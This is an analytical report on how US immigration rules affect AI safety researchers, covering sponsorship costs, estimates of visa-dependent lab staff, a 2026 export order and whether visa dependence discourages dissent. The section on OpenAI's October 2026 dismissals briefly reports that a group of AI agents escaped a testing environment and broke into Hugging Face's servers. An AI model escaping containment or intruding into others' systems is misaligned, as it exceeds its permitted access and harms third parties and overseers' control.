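With premium processing, the nonprofit would pay $3,925, about 3% of a $120,000 salary, plus legal fees. A funded organization can usually afford that. Finding someone to do the paperwork may be harder when one person already runs payroll, the office and the accounts.

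Some small AI safety organizations sponsor visas. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, filed three labor condition applications in 2023 and two in 2025, according to *Center for AI Safety — Visa Sponsorship*, a summary of Labor Department records by the immigration company Ellis. Two were for research engineers, at $102,149 and $120,000 a year. The others were for two project managers and a director of field-building, the work of bringing more people into AI safety. These filings are better evidence of sponsorship than a promise in a job advertisement, but they are only the first step and do not prove that the government approved a petition for each job.

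Ellis also found no labor certifications and concludes that the center does not sponsor green cards. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because some green card categories don't require certification. But very small employers do have trouble sponsoring green cards. To sponsor someone as an outstanding researcher in EB-1, a private employer must have at least three full-time researchers and documented achievements. In the categories that require a job offer, the employer must also show that it can pay the offered wage from the priority date until the worker becomes a permanent resident. A nonprofit funded by one-year grants may find that difficult.

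The researcher should ask a nonprofit separately about H-1B sponsorship and green card sponsorship. Green card sponsorship is less urgent if USCIS has already approved her lab's green card petition, because she keeps her priority date.

### Living on a grant

Suppose a foundation offers a researcher on an H-1B visa $90,000 to spend a year studying how models work internally. An American colleague could resign and accept the offer, but her H-1B covers only a particular job with a particular employer. The foundation wouldn't pay her a wage, supervise her or promise the Labor Department anything about her working conditions, so she would have no employer to file a new H-1B petition.

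If the grant pays her for research, she can't accept it alongside her lab job either, even if the money is called a stipend. The law is more lenient about unpaid reading and writing in her own time, but she should ask a lawyer before making it a full-time project.

An agent might be able to file an O-1 petition for her, though this suits performers better than scientists. If her adjustment application is pending and she has a work permit, she can accept the grant, as long as she can still show that she has or will have a job that qualifies for the green card.

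### Founding an organization

Neufeld (2025), of the think tank Institute for Progress, reports that immigrants founded 60% of the top AI startups in the United States. Many of these founders probably had green cards when they started their companies, so the figure is not evidence that someone on a work visa can easily start one.

According to Gupta, immigrants could not get status through a firm they controlled and had to wait for a green card before they founded one. That account relies on a 2018 memorandum, which USCIS withdrew in 2020. Since January 2025, the H-1B regulation has expressly allowed a company to petition for someone who owns more than half of it or holds a majority of the votes. There are three main conditions:

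- the company must have a real job for her and a legal presence in the United States;
- she must spend most of her time on work that requires her specialized degree, though she can also do tasks that come with owning and running the company;
- the first approval and the first extension can each last only 18 months, instead of the usual three years.

Raising money and hiring staff can fill a founder's first year. If a researcher's petition describes her as a scientist but she spends most of her week with donors, she could have trouble at the first extension. She might do better to co-found the organization with a citizen who runs it while she directs the research.

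A nonprofit has no owners, so if an independent board can overrule and dismiss the researcher, the limits on controlling owners probably don't apply and the nonprofit could sponsor her like any other employee. The board would then have power over her right to stay in the country, which she may not like after leaving a lab over a disagreement.

A visa holder at a lab can generally set up her own organization while she works there, but she can't start working for it until it has filed its own petition for her. Getting a green card through her organization is harder, because the Labor Department has to believe that the job was genuinely open to US workers. She would be better off petitioning for a green card herself, if she qualifies.

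Waiting for a green card before founding a company may have some benefit. Gupta, Qian and Sun (2024), in *Entrepreneur Experience & Success*, used differences in green card waits to study how prior work experience affects immigrants' first companies. Each extra year of experience raised a company's chance of going public within ten years by 0.6 percentage points. More experienced founders started with larger teams, partly because they could recruit former colleagues. This benefit matters little to someone who thinks a safety problem is urgent, and the estimate leaves out people who gave up on founding anything.

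### Practical ways around these limits

A researcher with a grant can sometimes be employed by a fiscal sponsor, a charity that takes on projects too small or too new to have their own legal identity. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, has been the fiscal sponsor of several AI safety projects. Under one arrangement, the project is legally part of the charity, which employs the staff and can file visa petitions for them. Under another, the charity only receives donations and passes them on, so it has no job to offer and can't sponsor anyone.

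If the fiscal sponsor takes 10% of the $90,000 grant, the remaining $81,000 would pay her for about four days a week at the lower of the two research engineer salaries above, before payroll taxes. The charity would also have to pay her the required wage while it employed her, and the cost of her journey home if it dismissed her before her approval ended. Some charities will not want those duties for a one-year project. When the grant runs out, the job ends and she needs another sponsor.

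A foundation could also give the money to a university that agrees to hire her. Universities routinely file H-1B petitions, but they may keep a large share of the grant for overhead and take months to create the post.

A researcher could try working at a nonprofit before leaving her lab if the nonprofit files its own petition for a second, part-time H-1B. If the lab later dismisses her, she still has status through the nonprofit, even at 15 hours a week, and could live partly on savings while she looks for something else. But the nonprofit has to pay her the required hourly wage for real work, and the arrangement suits someone at a university better than someone at a lab that guards its research.

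Several small organizations could share an immigration lawyer or an administrator who knows the forms, so that each wouldn't have to learn the process for one hire. Every employer would still have to sign its own petition and prove that it had the job and the money to pay for it. Training programs can also help. MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, has helped participants get visitor visas, but a visitor can't stay on and take a research job.

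Funders could pay for lawyers and premium processing when they make a grant to a nonprofit. They could also pay for a researcher's own EB-1A or national interest waiver petition, so that she could live on grants once she had a work permit. With a waiver, though, an Indian-born researcher would have to wait many years before she could do this.

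## How many AI researchers depend on an employer for their status?

Perhaps a sixth to a third of the researchers at leading US AI labs depend on their employer for the right to stay in the country. This is a rough guess because, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, company-level figures on foreign staff are not public. The better-known figures, including the often repeated 70%, mostly count researchers who were born or educated abroad, many of whom now have green cards or US citizenship.

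### From foreign degrees to temporary status

*Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) reports that about 72% of elite AI researchers earned their first degree outside the United States. Kraus does not limit the figure to people who work in the United States, so it includes researchers who have never needed a US visa.

In the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced more than 10,000 researchers with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's most selective. Of these researchers, 13% had US first degrees, and 89% of that group worked in the United States, making up about 12% of the total. Since 34% of all the researchers worked in the country, roughly two-thirds of those at US institutions had taken their first degree abroad. The share was 63% in 2022, according to figures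 in VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*.

Where someone earned a degree doesn't establish their citizenship. An American who studied at Oxford counts as foreign-educated, while an Indian citizen with a bachelor's degree from MIT does not.

Place of birth is not much better. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated in 2019 that more than half of the US AI workforce was foreign-born. CSET's *Voices of Innovation*, which used data up to September 2022, found that 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. But according to CSET, most of this group were late in their careers or retired, and about 74% had held university posts. They are a poor guide to the staff of an AI lab because they had decades to settle.

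Figures for students come closer to measuring immigration status. VOA reported that the National Foundation for American Policy, a research group, put the foreign share of graduate students in AI-related fields at 70% in 2023. Arnold and colleagues report that 62% of PhD students and 70% of master's students in computer science, information science and computer engineering were on temporary visas in 2017. These students depend on a university for their status, and after graduating they can work for a time without an employer's petition. Many will need a sponsor later, but some will leave the country or marry a citizen first.

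Arnold and colleagues also made provisional estimates in 2019 of how many people with significant AI skills entered each immigration route in a year.

| Route | Entrants with AI skills per year | Needs an employer's petition? |
|---|---|---|
| Work permission after a US degree | 10,000 to 15,000 | No |
| H-1B | Several thousand | Yes |
| J-1, for visiting scholars and trainees | A few thousand | No, but needs a program sponsor |
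| L-1 | About a thousand | Yes |
| O-1 | A few hundred | Yes |
| Employment-based green card | A few thousand | Usually, until granted |

Adding up the rows would count many people more than once, because a typical researcher graduates, works for a year or two on student status, gets an H-1B and later receives a green card. The table also doesn't show how long people stay on each route, which determines how many depend on an employer at any one time.

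### How many are on an H-1B?

*H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance*, a 2026 analysis by the think tank Economic Innovation Group, estimates that H-1B workers make up 4.3% of the US AI workforce. Jiaxin He and Sarah Eckhardt used approval records to identify about 1,000 people who received H-1Bs for AI work in fiscal year 2024. Of these, 811 had AI job titles and 232 had technical jobs at small AI companies. To estimate the total number of H-1B workers in AI, they applied the AI share of employers' wage filings to the 85,000 H-1Bs available under the cap each year from 2020 to 2025 and assumed that everyone stayed for six years.

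EIG estimates that AI jobs make up 0.06% of all US jobs, or roughly 95,000. On that basis, 4.3% is about 4,000 people. But estimates of the AI workforce vary so much that the percentage means little by itself. The same 4,000 people would be 8% of a workforce of 50,000 or 2% of a workforce of 200,000, which is about the range EIG gives.

The estimate leaves out everyone on an O-1 visa, university researchers outside the H-1B cap, and people who have stayed beyond six years while waiting for a green card. It may also miss researchers at large companies if their job titles don't mention AI. Most of the AI workforce doesn't do research, and the share of visa holders at a frontier lab, which recruits heavily from PhD programs, is probably much higher than 4.3%.

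### A guess for one lab

Suppose a lab has 100 researchers in the United States and their backgrounds resemble those of the NeurIPS authors. About 66 would have first degrees from abroad. If half of them have since become permanent residents or citizens, 33 are still on temporary status. If a quarter of those 33 have work permission that needs no employer's petition, for example as recent graduates or through a spouse, about 25 depend on an employer for their status.

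If two-thirds of the 66 have settled instead of half, the result is about 17; if only one-third have, it is 33. These shares are assumptions, which a lab's human resources department could quickly replace with actual figures.

The proportion is probably higher among people a few years out of a PhD. A Chinese-born researcher who graduated in 2021 could easily still be waiting for a green card, while a German classmate whose employer applied promptly probably has one. A safety team that hires mainly new graduates might therefore have a higher proportion of visa-dependent members than the lab as a whole.

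All these figures are for the United States. The UK's annual count of Global Talent visas cannot be used for a comparable estimate because it includes artists and scientists in every field.

### What the labs' filings can show

Labor Department records list the employers that file labor condition applications, the wage filings that precede an H-1B petition. People often mistake the number of filings for the number of visa workers. One filing can cover several jobs, and one researcher may need a new filing when she is hired, extends her stay or moves to another city. An employer may also file for someone who then loses the lottery or turns down the job.

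OpenAI filed 28 labor condition applications in 2023, 96 in 2024 and 165 in 2025, according to Ellis' *OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The *OpenAI* page on FrogHire, a visa-sponsorship website, lists 239 in fiscal year 2026, a rise of 104%, which implies 117 the year before. The two sites may define years or combine legal entities differently; Ellis lists nine older filings under OpenAI, Inc. on a separate page. Both compilations show that OpenAI now sponsors far more often than in 2023, though its staff also grew quickly.

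Immigration service data show 219 H-1B beneficiaries approved for Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, according to *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026). This figure is closer to a count of people, but some beneficiaries may have left since, others may not be researchers, and anyone whose H-1B the company extended may appear twice.

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to make little use of labor certification. Ellis found two applications by OpenAI in 2025 and none by Anthropic as of August 2026. Ellis' *Anthropic, PBC* concludes from this that Anthropic does not sponsor green cards. But some green card routes skip certification, so the records cannot rule out sponsorship, just as they cannot for the Center for AI Safety.

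Google DeepMind is part of Google, so filings in Google's name would mix DeepMind's researchers with a much larger number of other engineers. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, made few filings, and only two were for research engineers. At an organization that small, one hire can change the share of visa-dependent staff by several percentage points.

None of these wage filings covers the O-1. A social media post in May 2026 claimed that up to half of OpenAI's researchers were on O-1s. That is plausible for a company that hires many published researchers, but the figure has no traceable source and public filings can neither confirm nor refute it, so it is better to disregard it.

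Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot surveyed recent graduates of leading US doctoral programs in AI for *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* (2020). According to CSET, non-citizens working outside the United States were more likely than those working inside it to be temporary residents with no plans to settle. This suggests that those who stayed in the United States often had permanent residence or wanted it.

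In a 2021 survey cited by Kraus, 69% of US-based AI researchers said that visa difficulties facing foreign researchers and students were a serious problem for high-quality research. This figure doesn't measure how many respondents depended on a sponsor, since citizens may also have agreed, for example because a colleague couldn't get a visa. Both surveys sampled the field as a whole, and neither result gives a separate figure for safety researchers.

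### Do the findings about H-1B workers apply?

The economic studies described earlier suggest that workers waiting for a green card change employers perhaps a fifth to a third less often than they otherwise would. Researchers at leading labs can probably move more easily than most of those workers.

The most obvious difference is pay. The median salary in OpenAI's H-1B filings is $285,000, according to Ellis, while EIG puts the average for H-1B workers in AI at $150,000. A researcher on $285,000 can more easily afford her own immigration lawyer, a self-filed green card petition and several months without work. Her savings can also make it less frightening to spend part of the grace period abroad, though they do not lengthen that period.

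She also has more employers willing to sponsor her than most H-1B workers do. The labs compete hard for experienced people and already have lawyers who file petitions. In 2023, Anthropic told the government that it had used the H-1B to fill specialized jobs but that the program's limits made hiring difficult (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*). An employer with that complaint is unlikely to reject a strong candidate from a rival just because she needs a petition.

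In 2019, Arnold and colleagues described a less favorable market, in which many employers were reluctant to hire sponsored workers from other companies and AI workers often stayed in their first jobs because they were afraid to risk another application. This account is valuable because it is specifically about AI, but it doesn't measure how many people were stuck, and it predates the current competition for researchers. It may still describe smaller employers better than the leading labs.

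Many lab researchers can qualify for an O-1 or EB-1, which gives them alternatives to the H-1B lottery and the slower green card categories. The small number of labor certification filings is consistent with this. It also affects how well Wright's results apply, because Wright measured how much less people changed employers after certification, a step that researchers who file their own EB-1A petitions never go through. But the small number could also mean that the labs have not yet started green card applications for many of their staff, who would then stay on temporary status for longer.

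Hunt's finding that visa holders move about as often as Americans probably applies to few H-1B holders in AI, because Hunt's main comparison excludes people who arrived as students. In EIG's data, nearly four in five new H-1B holders in AI had finished their education at US universities, compared with 52% of all new H-1B holders. Most of those in AI had presumably arrived as students.

Nationality makes changing employers harder for many lab researchers, though perhaps less so than for the Indian workers who feature heavily in the economic studies. *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent* (Fry and Glennon, 2025) finds that immigrants, particularly those from low- and middle-income countries in Asia, play a central role at US frontier AI companies. In 2022, 38% of top researchers at US institutions had first degrees from China. The Carnegie Endowment reports that this share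 had risen to about 42% by 2025. Chinese-born researchers face a long green card queue, though a much shorter one than Indians do.

Rahman reports that the government has also suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from the labor certification program, which closes the ordinary green card route at those companies. A researcher at Microsoft who needs certification may have to change employers to get it. Microsoft is also now a less useful alternative for researchers elsewhere who will need a new certification.

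Specialization can matter more than any of these factors. A typical software engineer on an H-1B can apply to hundreds of companies, but someone who tests unreleased models for signs of deception may have five or six suitable employers. If her best work is confidential, she will also find it harder to prove her standing in the field for an O-1 or an EB-1.

The general estimates therefore probably overstate how much visa rules restrict well-published researchers who want to move between leading labs. They may understate how much the rules restrict a Chinese-born specialist with few publications, especially if she wants to join a nonprofit that has never sponsored anyone.

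### The export order of June 2026

For about two weeks in June 2026, foreign staff at Anthropic faced a restriction that changing employers would not have lifted. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a license before giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, "including foreign national Anthropic employees", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers.

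On June 26, the Commerce Department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from its export controls on Mythos 5 but not from those on Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department withdrew the controls on both models on June 30.

The order did not apply to US citizens or lawful residents, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. A Chinese citizen with a green card could therefore still use the models, but a Canadian on an O-1 visa needed a license. The order restricted more people than visa-dependent researchers, because it also covered recent graduates and people working through a spouse's status. A green card would have protected a safety researcher's work on one of these models as well as her right to stay in the country.

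The legal basis for the order was doubtful. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that a company exports nothing to someone who sends a prompt to a hosted model, because she doesn't receive the underlying technology. But giving her access to the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, probably is an export. The government would therefore have a stronger case for restricting researchers who work directly with the weights than for restricting ordinary users.

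The government could issue a similar order for another lab's models. The Information reported that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models, but industry opposition kept the idea out of a June executive order, according to Just Security. Anthropic has since warned investors that its positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", Rahman reports. Rahman describes no such action against Anthropic's staff.

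Older export rules could also limit some safety work. Just Security argues that testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon may produce export-controlled information. It adds that labs may need to exclude Chinese nationals from some of these tests, because US arms-export rules generally deny licenses for them. If labs follow that advice, a Chinese researcher who specializes in such testing could find another lab willing to sponsor her visa but unable to give her the same work.

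## Does visa dependence press safety researchers to stay with their organization's agenda?

Visa dependence probably presses some safety researchers to stay with their organization's agenda, but the evidence supports only part of this claim. Visa rules make it harder to leave an employer, and economists have found that workers waiting for green cards leave less often. The ideas that visa-dependent safety researchers also object less, and that their organization's research agenda is therefore challenged less, are inferences. Both are most plausible for a researcher who is early in the green card process and knows of few other employers that would sponsor her.

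### Staying, changing agenda and keeping quiet

A researcher can stay with her employer without staying on its agenda, and she can do both while voicing disagreement. The hypothetical researcher in San Francisco, who thinks her lab should put more effort into studying how models work internally, could change her agenda without changing employers by transferring to a team that does this work. She could also move to a rival and keep much the same agenda, training models to behave well. Or she could keep her post and argue for a change of direction at every planning meeting.

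Visa rules directly restrict only a researcher's choice of employer and general type of job. They indirectly affect which safety problem she works on when her lab won't fund the work she wants to do and nobody who would fund it can sponsor her.

Visa dependence may press a safety researcher less toward her own lab's agenda than toward the kinds of work that sponsoring employers pay for, because she can move to a rival lab fairly easily but can hardly ever live on a grant. If all the large labs neglect the same problem, she will find it hard to work on that problem anywhere.

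### The argument

The case for worrying about this has five steps:

1. Some safety staff depend on their employer for the right to stay in the country.
2. Leaving or being dismissed costs them more than it costs their colleagues.
3. The higher cost makes them less likely to leave or object.
4. The effect is large enough to matter beside pay, equity and belief in the work.
5. The organization's agenda therefore meets less challenge than it otherwise would.

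Nobody has published a count of visa-dependent staff on safety teams, and the guess of a sixth to a third is for lab researchers in general. Senior staff have the most influence over an agenda and have had the longest time to get green cards, but an Indian-born team leader could still need a sponsor after ten years. Junior staff have had less time, and they run many of the experiments and may be the first to see a result that counts against the agenda. The first step of the argument probably holds for large labs, though it may be false of a particular team.

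The best objection to the second step is that rival labs readily sponsor researchers. This objection mostly holds for a planned move between leading labs. An H-1B researcher can have an offer and a filed petition before she resigns, so her visa status adds some paperwork, a small risk of denial and perhaps a second labor certification.

The objection is weaker when a researcher is suddenly dismissed. She has at most 60 days to find a new sponsor, and a rival may hesitate to hire someone another lab has just fired. The objection also fails if she wants to join a nonprofit that has never sponsored anyone. The added harm from leaving can therefore range from almost nothing to losing her home, depending on how she leaves and where she wants to go.

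### Does the extra cost change what people do?

Visa dependence probably makes safety researchers less likely to leave an organization whose agenda they doubt, since workers waiting for a green card change employers less often than they otherwise would. The applicants Hunt studied seemed to tolerate a somewhat worse job but not a much worse one. If safety researchers are similar, visa rules hold back those with moderate doubts about an agenda more than those who think it is dangerous.

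Some researchers who doubt their lab's agenda don't need to leave, because a large lab has several safety teams and may let them transfer. This helps only if the lab has a team that does the work the researcher wants to do. A transfer also doesn't change how the lab divides its effort, which may be what she objects to, and it might disrupt a green card application that is still at an early stage.

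Another objection is that people join safety teams because they believe in the mission, and someone who has moved to another country for it may believe in it more than most. Visa holders might then stay because they agree with the lab. Roach and Skrentny's survey gives some support to the idea that they are committed and not easily frightened, since the foreign PhD students in it were more tolerant of risk than the Americans. But a person can believe in reducing the risks from AI and lose faith in one lab's way of doing it. Still, because people who believe in the mission are more likely to choose these jobs, the fact that visa holders stay isn't enough to show that they are under pressure.

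Whether depending on a visa makes someone less likely to object is harder to predict. A researcher who can't easily leave has more reason to try to improve her organization than a colleague who could leave instead of arguing. But her objection carries less weight if her manager knows she can't easily leave, and she has more to lose if it annoys him. I expect most researchers in this position to be more cautious about objecting, but that is a judgment about people, not a finding.

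### What is known about visas and speaking up

The economic studies described earlier measure job changes, promotions and pay. They don't record who objected to what, so they can't test the claim about silence.

*Filing a Wage Complaint for H-1B LCA Violations*, a law firm's guide, says many H-1B workers suffer in silence because they fear retaliation or losing their status, and it calls both fears unfounded. This is a lawyer's impression, without figures, and it concerns people whose employers have broken wage rules. A worker with a legal claim to unpaid wages is also in a stronger position than a researcher who thinks her lab has chosen the wrong experiments.

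Lab staff have complained publicly about pressure to keep quiet, but for reasons other than visas. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter objecting to broad confidentiality agreements, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The signatories also cited fear of retaliation, according to a letter from advocacy groups published by the Senate Judiciary Committee. Those pressures apply to citizens too. The accounts by or about foreign technology staff described earlier concern changing policy, a refused visa and a denied green card, not pressure to keep quiet at work. A researcher who keeps quiet to protect her immigration status is unlikely to say so publicly, so public statements are a poor way to measure the problem.

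Tight restrictions on changing employers can give employers power over migrant workers. Wright cites a study of the United Arab Emirates, where firms paid migrants roughly 51% of the value of their work before a reform eased those restrictions. But the H-1B allows much more movement, and an employer with power over researchers' wages does not necessarily have power over their opinions.

The closest evidence on research direction is about where people work. The long green card queue seems to have kept Chinese graduates with US doctorates out of startups, and laid-off visa holders were less likely than other workers to change roles. Neither finding shows that anyone dropped a research question, but both make it more plausible that visa rules sometimes determine which questions a person is paid to study.

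### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

A recent dispute at OpenAI shows why the risk of dismissal matters. In July 2026, the company revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate.

On October 1, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the incident, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Jasmine Wang was a program manager.

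OpenAI said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) reports. The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It had not disclosed the specific violations by October 9.

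The three gave a different account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow the existing policies while the company was still developing its rules for an unprecedented investigation. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking information to the press about a new OpenAI model.

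Korbak also wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute from the published accounts. OpenAI may have evidence it can't release, and the three have an interest in defending their conduct. Nothing in the dispute shows whether any of them needed a visa sponsor, so any claim about that would be a guess.

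The case is relevant because it shows how quickly a job can end. Korbak described a meeting with the head of safety, after which a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. If that happened to a researcher on an H-1B, her 60-day grace period would normally start the next day, before she had begun looking for work. The three also warned that their former colleagues no longer knew what was allowed. If so, a cautious visa holder has reason to avoid anything that might be forbidden, including work with outsiders that her managers would have welcomed.

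But three dismissals don't establish a rate, and the parties disagree about whether dissent had anything to do with them. The letter also mentions that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. Signing with hundreds of others is presumably much safer than objecting alone, so a visa-dependent researcher may prefer it.

### What might dissent cost?

A simple calculation helps to compare the visa risk with other pressures. It is an illustration, not an estimate:

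expected extra cost of dissent = chance of dismissal × chance of finding no sponsor in time × loss

Suppose that speaking out adds 5 percentage points to the chance that a sponsored researcher's lab dismisses her. If she is dismissed, she has a 20% chance of finding no new sponsor in time. Having to leave the country would then cost her two years' pay, on top of what dismissal would cost a citizen. The expected extra cost is 0.05 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.02 years' pay, or about one week's. If the government abolished the grace period and her chance of finding no sponsor in time rose to 80%, the expected extra cost would be 0.08 years' pay, or about four weeks'.

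All these inputs are guesses. The 20% has some indirect support from the Revelio Labs figures on laid-off H-1B workers, though those workers had not fallen out with their employers. The 5% has no such support, and it should vary greatly with what she does.

| Case | Chance of dismissal | No sponsor in time | Loss, in years' pay | Expected cost, in years' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% | 20% | 2 | 0.02 |
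| No grace period | 5% | 80% | 2 | 0.08 |
| Mild objection in a meeting | 0.5% | 20% | 2 | 0.002 |
| Serious dispute over confidential material | 30% | 20% | 2 | 0.12 |
| Much greater loss from leaving the country | 5% | 20% | 10 | 0.10 |

On these numbers, a mild objection costs her about half a day's pay and a serious dispute costs about six weeks' pay, so how she dissents matters more than her exact chance of finding a sponsor.

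The figure for abolition is probably too high, because many researchers who missed the deadline would find a sponsor soon afterwards and come back. If 20% lose two years' pay, as before, and another 60% lose only three months', the expected cost is 0.0275 years' pay, not 0.08. However, according to Shen, DHS has acknowledged that abolition could put some workers into deportation proceedings, which would be worse than an expensive trip home.

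Financial pressure can be much stronger than this. On the $285,000 median salary in OpenAI's H-1B filings, 0.02 years' pay is $5,700. If dismissal would cost a researcher $1 million in unvested stock, a 5% risk of dismissal is an expected loss of $50,000, whether or not she is a citizen. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. His case suggests that equity can be a strong reason to keep quiet, though it doesn't silence everyone.

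Expected cost may understate how heavily the visa risk weighs on a researcher. In the starting case, she faces a 1% chance that her family will have to leave the country, and people pay a lot to insure against less likely disasters. She may also overestimate the risk if she doesn't know the rules. Even so, visa status looks like a weaker pressure than equity or belief in the work when the disagreement is an ordinary one at a leading lab. It could become a main pressure for someone whose dissent might get her fired, or who would lose a life she has spent ten years building.

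### Would the agenda meet less challenge?

Even if visa-dependent staff object less, their colleagues may raise the same points. Suppose eight members of a team doubt its agenda, and two of them depend on the lab for their visas. If each of the eight would normally have a 40% chance of objecting, and visa worries lower that to 30% for the two, the expected number of objections falls from 3.2 to 3.0, a difference the team's leader would hardly notice.

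Now suppose that only two people have seen a worrying result, and both are visa-dependent. The chance that at least one of them raises it falls from 64% to 51%. These numbers are invented too, but they suggest that visa dependence is more likely to suppress a doubt that depends on one experiment or one person's expertise than a widely shared doubt, which will probably come out anyway.

Citizens also stay at labs whose agendas they question, because they like their colleagues, their stock has not vested, or they think they can do more good from inside. If most of them also keep quiet, visa status explains only a small part of why researchers at a lab rarely argue with its agenda, and giving them all green cards would not lead to much more argument.

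### Do whistleblower laws protect immigration status?

US law generally bars employers from retaliating against workers who exercise their workplace rights, whatever their immigration status, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. A researcher on a visa therefore has the same protection as a citizen, but the usual remedies are slow and don't extend her permission to stay in the country.

| Law or rule | Could it cover a warning about AI safety? | What could it do for her status? |
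|---|---|---|
| H-1B retaliation rule | No | May let her seek another job if she can otherwise stay |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for serious dangers | Nothing directly, but a court can act early |
| Federal AI whistleblower bill | Yes, if Congress passes it | Nothing directly, but it offers reinstatement |
| "Compelling circumstances" work permit | Possibly, if the lab retaliates | Lets some people in the green card queue work |

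The H-1B program's retaliation rule protects workers who report violations of the H-1B rules, such as underpayment, but not a researcher whom an AI lab dismisses for warning about a model. An employer that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to $9,624 and a ban of at least two years on filing petitions, according to eCFR's *Enforcement of H-1B Labor Condition Applications and H-1B1 and E-3 Labor Attestations* (2026). For an AI lab, the ban would be much worse than the fine. The government can also order the employer to reinstate the worker, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #62R* (2016).

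SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, fits her situation much better. Its whistleblower provisions cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing certain safety risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). That should include many safety researchers. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or for reporting a violation of SB 53.

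The law makes such a case easier to win. Once the employee shows that her report probably contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also ask for a temporary court order while the case is pending, and the judge must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other staff into silence (Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025)).

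The section doesn't mention immigration status, though other state laws may offer some protection. A state court can't order the federal government to let her stay, but an order that put her back on the payroll within the 60 days might preserve her status in practice. If the lab had already withdrawn its petition, it would have to file a new one.

The federal proposal, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), is slower and was still pending in August 2026. A worker would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to court if there was no final decision after 180 days, three times the length of the grace period. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and damages. But by then she might be living abroad and need a new petition and visa to return. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, proposes letting courts step in as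 soon as there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation. That change would probably help visa holders most.

Both measures leave out much of what safety researchers argue about. For example, a researcher who argues that a lab should spend more on interpretability is not reporting a specific danger. Neither measure lists outside evaluators such as METR among the people to whom a worker can safely report.

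Some people in the green card queue can also apply for a special work permit. USCIS (2023) lists an employer dispute or retaliation among the "compelling circumstances" that can justify one. The applicant must have an approved immigrant petition, must still be waiting for a green card to become available, and must not have applied for adjustment of status. An Indian-born researcher whose lab fired her could meet these conditions.

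The permit is discretionary, though, and a researcher should check that USCIS still follows the 2023 guidance. Approval could take five to almost 15 months, during which she could not work, according to *USCIS issues guidance on “compelling circumstances” EADs*, an undated note by the law firm Constangy. She must also apply while in valid status or during the grace period. If DHS abolished the grace period, a researcher dismissed without warning would have no time to apply.

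### What can an organization do?

An organization that wants its staff to challenge its agenda can remove much of the extra risk itself. The most useful step is probably to start green card sponsorship in a researcher's first months, because every month of delay prolongs the period when she is most constrained. Sponsorship that starts in her third year could make her less free to leave just when she knows enough to have serious doubts about the agenda.

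The organization could also promise not to withdraw an approved green card petition if she leaves within 180 days of the approval. It can't make the same promise about an H-1B petition, because it has to report her departure. Better still, it could pay for a petition that she files for herself or, in the UK, help her apply for a Global Talent visa, because these routes make her less dependent on the organization.

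Paid notice would help most in a sudden dismissal. With three months' notice, a researcher would have about 150 days to find a new sponsor instead of 60. The lab should keep her employed and give her real work, such as writing up results that aren't sensitive, because garden leave or a lump sum might not extend her status. At a salary of $285,000, three months' notice costs about $71,000, which is small for a leading lab but large for an eight-person nonprofit. If an employer offers paid notice to everyone, staff don't have to reveal their immigration status to get it.

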